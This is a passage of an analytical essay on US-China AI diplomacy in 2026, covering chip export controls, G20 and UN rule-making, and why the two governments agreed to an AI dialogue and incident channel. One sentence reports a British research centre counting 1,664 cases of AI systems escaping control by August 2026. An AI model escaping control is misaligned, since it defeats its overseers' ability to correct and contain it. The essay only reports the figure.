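On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips. AsiaOne reports that the new steps cover chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power. A company in Shanghai could otherwise train a model on American chips in another country without importing any. Nvidia's H200 remained the most advanced chip that China could buy with a licence, though it is not the company's best. Bessent said that Chinese buyers had ordered few H200s while China tried to build its own supply.

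The same day, a journalist asked China's foreign ministry about an agreement on AI supply chains that the United States had signed with nine countries. Spokeswoman Mao Ning answered that AI belonged to all humanity and that countries should not form closed, exclusive groups, according to Zeng (2026) in *Foreign Ministry: China and the US Remain in Contact on a Leaders' Meeting*. China's UN ambassador had said much the same in 2023.

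American officials were open about wanting to win the AI race. In June, Bessent said America's biggest risk on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September, less than two weeks before the talks in New York, he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). Huxiu reports that American agencies had also just accused six Chinese companies of *distillation*, or training a model on the output of someone else's model. China responded to the accusation and still came to the talks.

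Xi's public language was more cooperative. The two governments have also tried to keep these disputes out of the AI dialogue. According to Huxiu, Greer said chip controls were not on the agenda in New York. Bessent insisted after Shenzhen that the promise on military decisions had nothing to do with competition.

Grieco's formula shows why a government might cooperate on accidents and compete over chips at the same time. Suppose a working alert channel is worth 2 to each country. Because their gains are equal, the channel is still worth 2 to the United States however much it worries about relative gains. But suppose that selling China better chips brings the United States 2 and China 6. If the United States gives the gap between the two gains a weight of 1, the sale is worth 2 − 1 × (6 − 2) = −2, and it refuses.

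Some kinds of cooperation are hard to separate from competition. Bucknall and colleagues warned that sharing testing methods could reveal ways to get more out of a model. Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told EconoTimes that the two sides might begin by exchanging limited, non-sensitive technical information, but that distrust could slow them down. Chip controls might also complicate any later treaty, because if China makes most of its own chips, other countries will no longer be able to estimate its computing power from foreign sales records.

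### Britain, the G20 and the United Nations

Other governments want AI agreements that include more countries than the United States and China. On 2 September 2026, G20 ministers issued a statement on AI and national sovereignty. Sovereignty is a relatively easy principle for the two rivals to accept, because China's leaders invoke it against foreign interference in their information policy and the Trump administration wants no international body to regulate American companies. But because the principle lets every government decide for itself, it gives them little to cooperate on.

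Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office set out Andy Burnham's plan to use it for a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails:

- human oversight of AI
- disclosure of risks and incidents
- independent checks
- beneficial use

Governments have repeatedly endorsed human oversight and beneficial AI. Disclosure and independent checks would add more than another endorsement if the compact specifies who must disclose what and who does the checking. A shared G20 definition of an AI incident could also help the United States and China run their own channel.

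Burnham will need both the United States and China to agree, because the G20 works by consensus. Trump said on the day of the Shenzhen meeting that he would not allow strong regulations to "control and suppress" AI. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If the G20 talks are slow, they could delay a British law.

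Talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action, have come closer to detailed rules. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules. Experts have two years to draft a text. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that governments did not decide whether the text would be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

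How much the rules achieve could depend on their definitions. China has long said it supports banning some autonomous weapons, but it counts a weapon as unacceptable only if, among other things, nobody can stop it after launch. A drone that chose its own targets but had an off switch would fall outside such a ban. Military plans are also moving faster than the talks. Nine days after the decision in Geneva, an internal Pentagon memo set a target of October 2027 for a new Autonomous Warfare Command to begin work, according to DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

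### Principles, alarm or a thaw

An optimist could point out that the two governments went from one fruitless meeting on AI in 2024 to agreeing on a regular dialogue and an incident channel by 2026. They agreed even though the American president had rejected international AI rules and the dispute over chips was getting worse. China's foreign ministry called the dialogue an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026). On this view, the details may be unsettled only because the work has just begun.

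A sceptic would answer that the agreements have not become steadily more precise, since the Lima statement of 2024 is clearer than anything the leaders are known to have agreed in Shenzhen. Officials have so far agreed mainly to talk, which commits them to little, and neither government is known to have given up anything to make the other safer. The agreements also leave out election interference and covert influence, where each side would have to give up tactics it could use against the other.

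On the public record, the sceptic more accurately describes what the two governments have done so far. But the optimist is right that an incident channel can be useful even if neither side slows its AI development, as long as someone answers it and both sides know when to use it.

Earlier AI principles probably contributed some of the language. China's 2023 initiative called for human control of AI, the leaders applied the idea to nuclear weapons in Lima, and Xi repeated it in Shenzhen. The principles had also made it normal for the two governments to discuss AI safety. Yet China's commerce ministry counted the September talks as a first dialogue, and finance and trade officials led them instead of the diplomats who had met in Geneva. Preparation was not much faster the second time, taking about four months from Beijing to New York, compared with six months from the leaders' agreement in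 California to Geneva. This limited continuity suggests that the earlier texts did not save much work.

Alarm about AI's progress fits the timing better. Huxiu cites a British research centre that had recorded 1,664 cases of AI systems escaping control by August 2026, including 306 in July, though more use of AI and more attention to failures would also raise the count. Chinese models had also nearly caught up. On one popular ranking, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 39 points, so users would prefer it only about 56% of the time. American officials had more reason to worry about accidents in Chinese models once those models were almost as capable as American ones. The ship incident, if CNN's sources are right, showed them that their own side could also make a dangerous mistake.

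Better overall relations probably also contributed to the September agreement on AI, which was one of eight items, alongside others on trade, drugs and pandas. Trump and Xi wanted results to announce, and a dialogue is an easy one. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts expect the new chip limits and an unfinished tariff deal to test the improved relations.

These explanations lead to different predictions. If the thaw matters most, the AI dialogue should stall when the next trade dispute breaks out, just as China suspended nuclear talks over Taiwan in 2024. If alarm matters most, officials should keep meeting through the dispute and work faster after a serious accident. The trade truce expires in January 2027 unless the leaders extend it, which they said in Shenzhen they would do.
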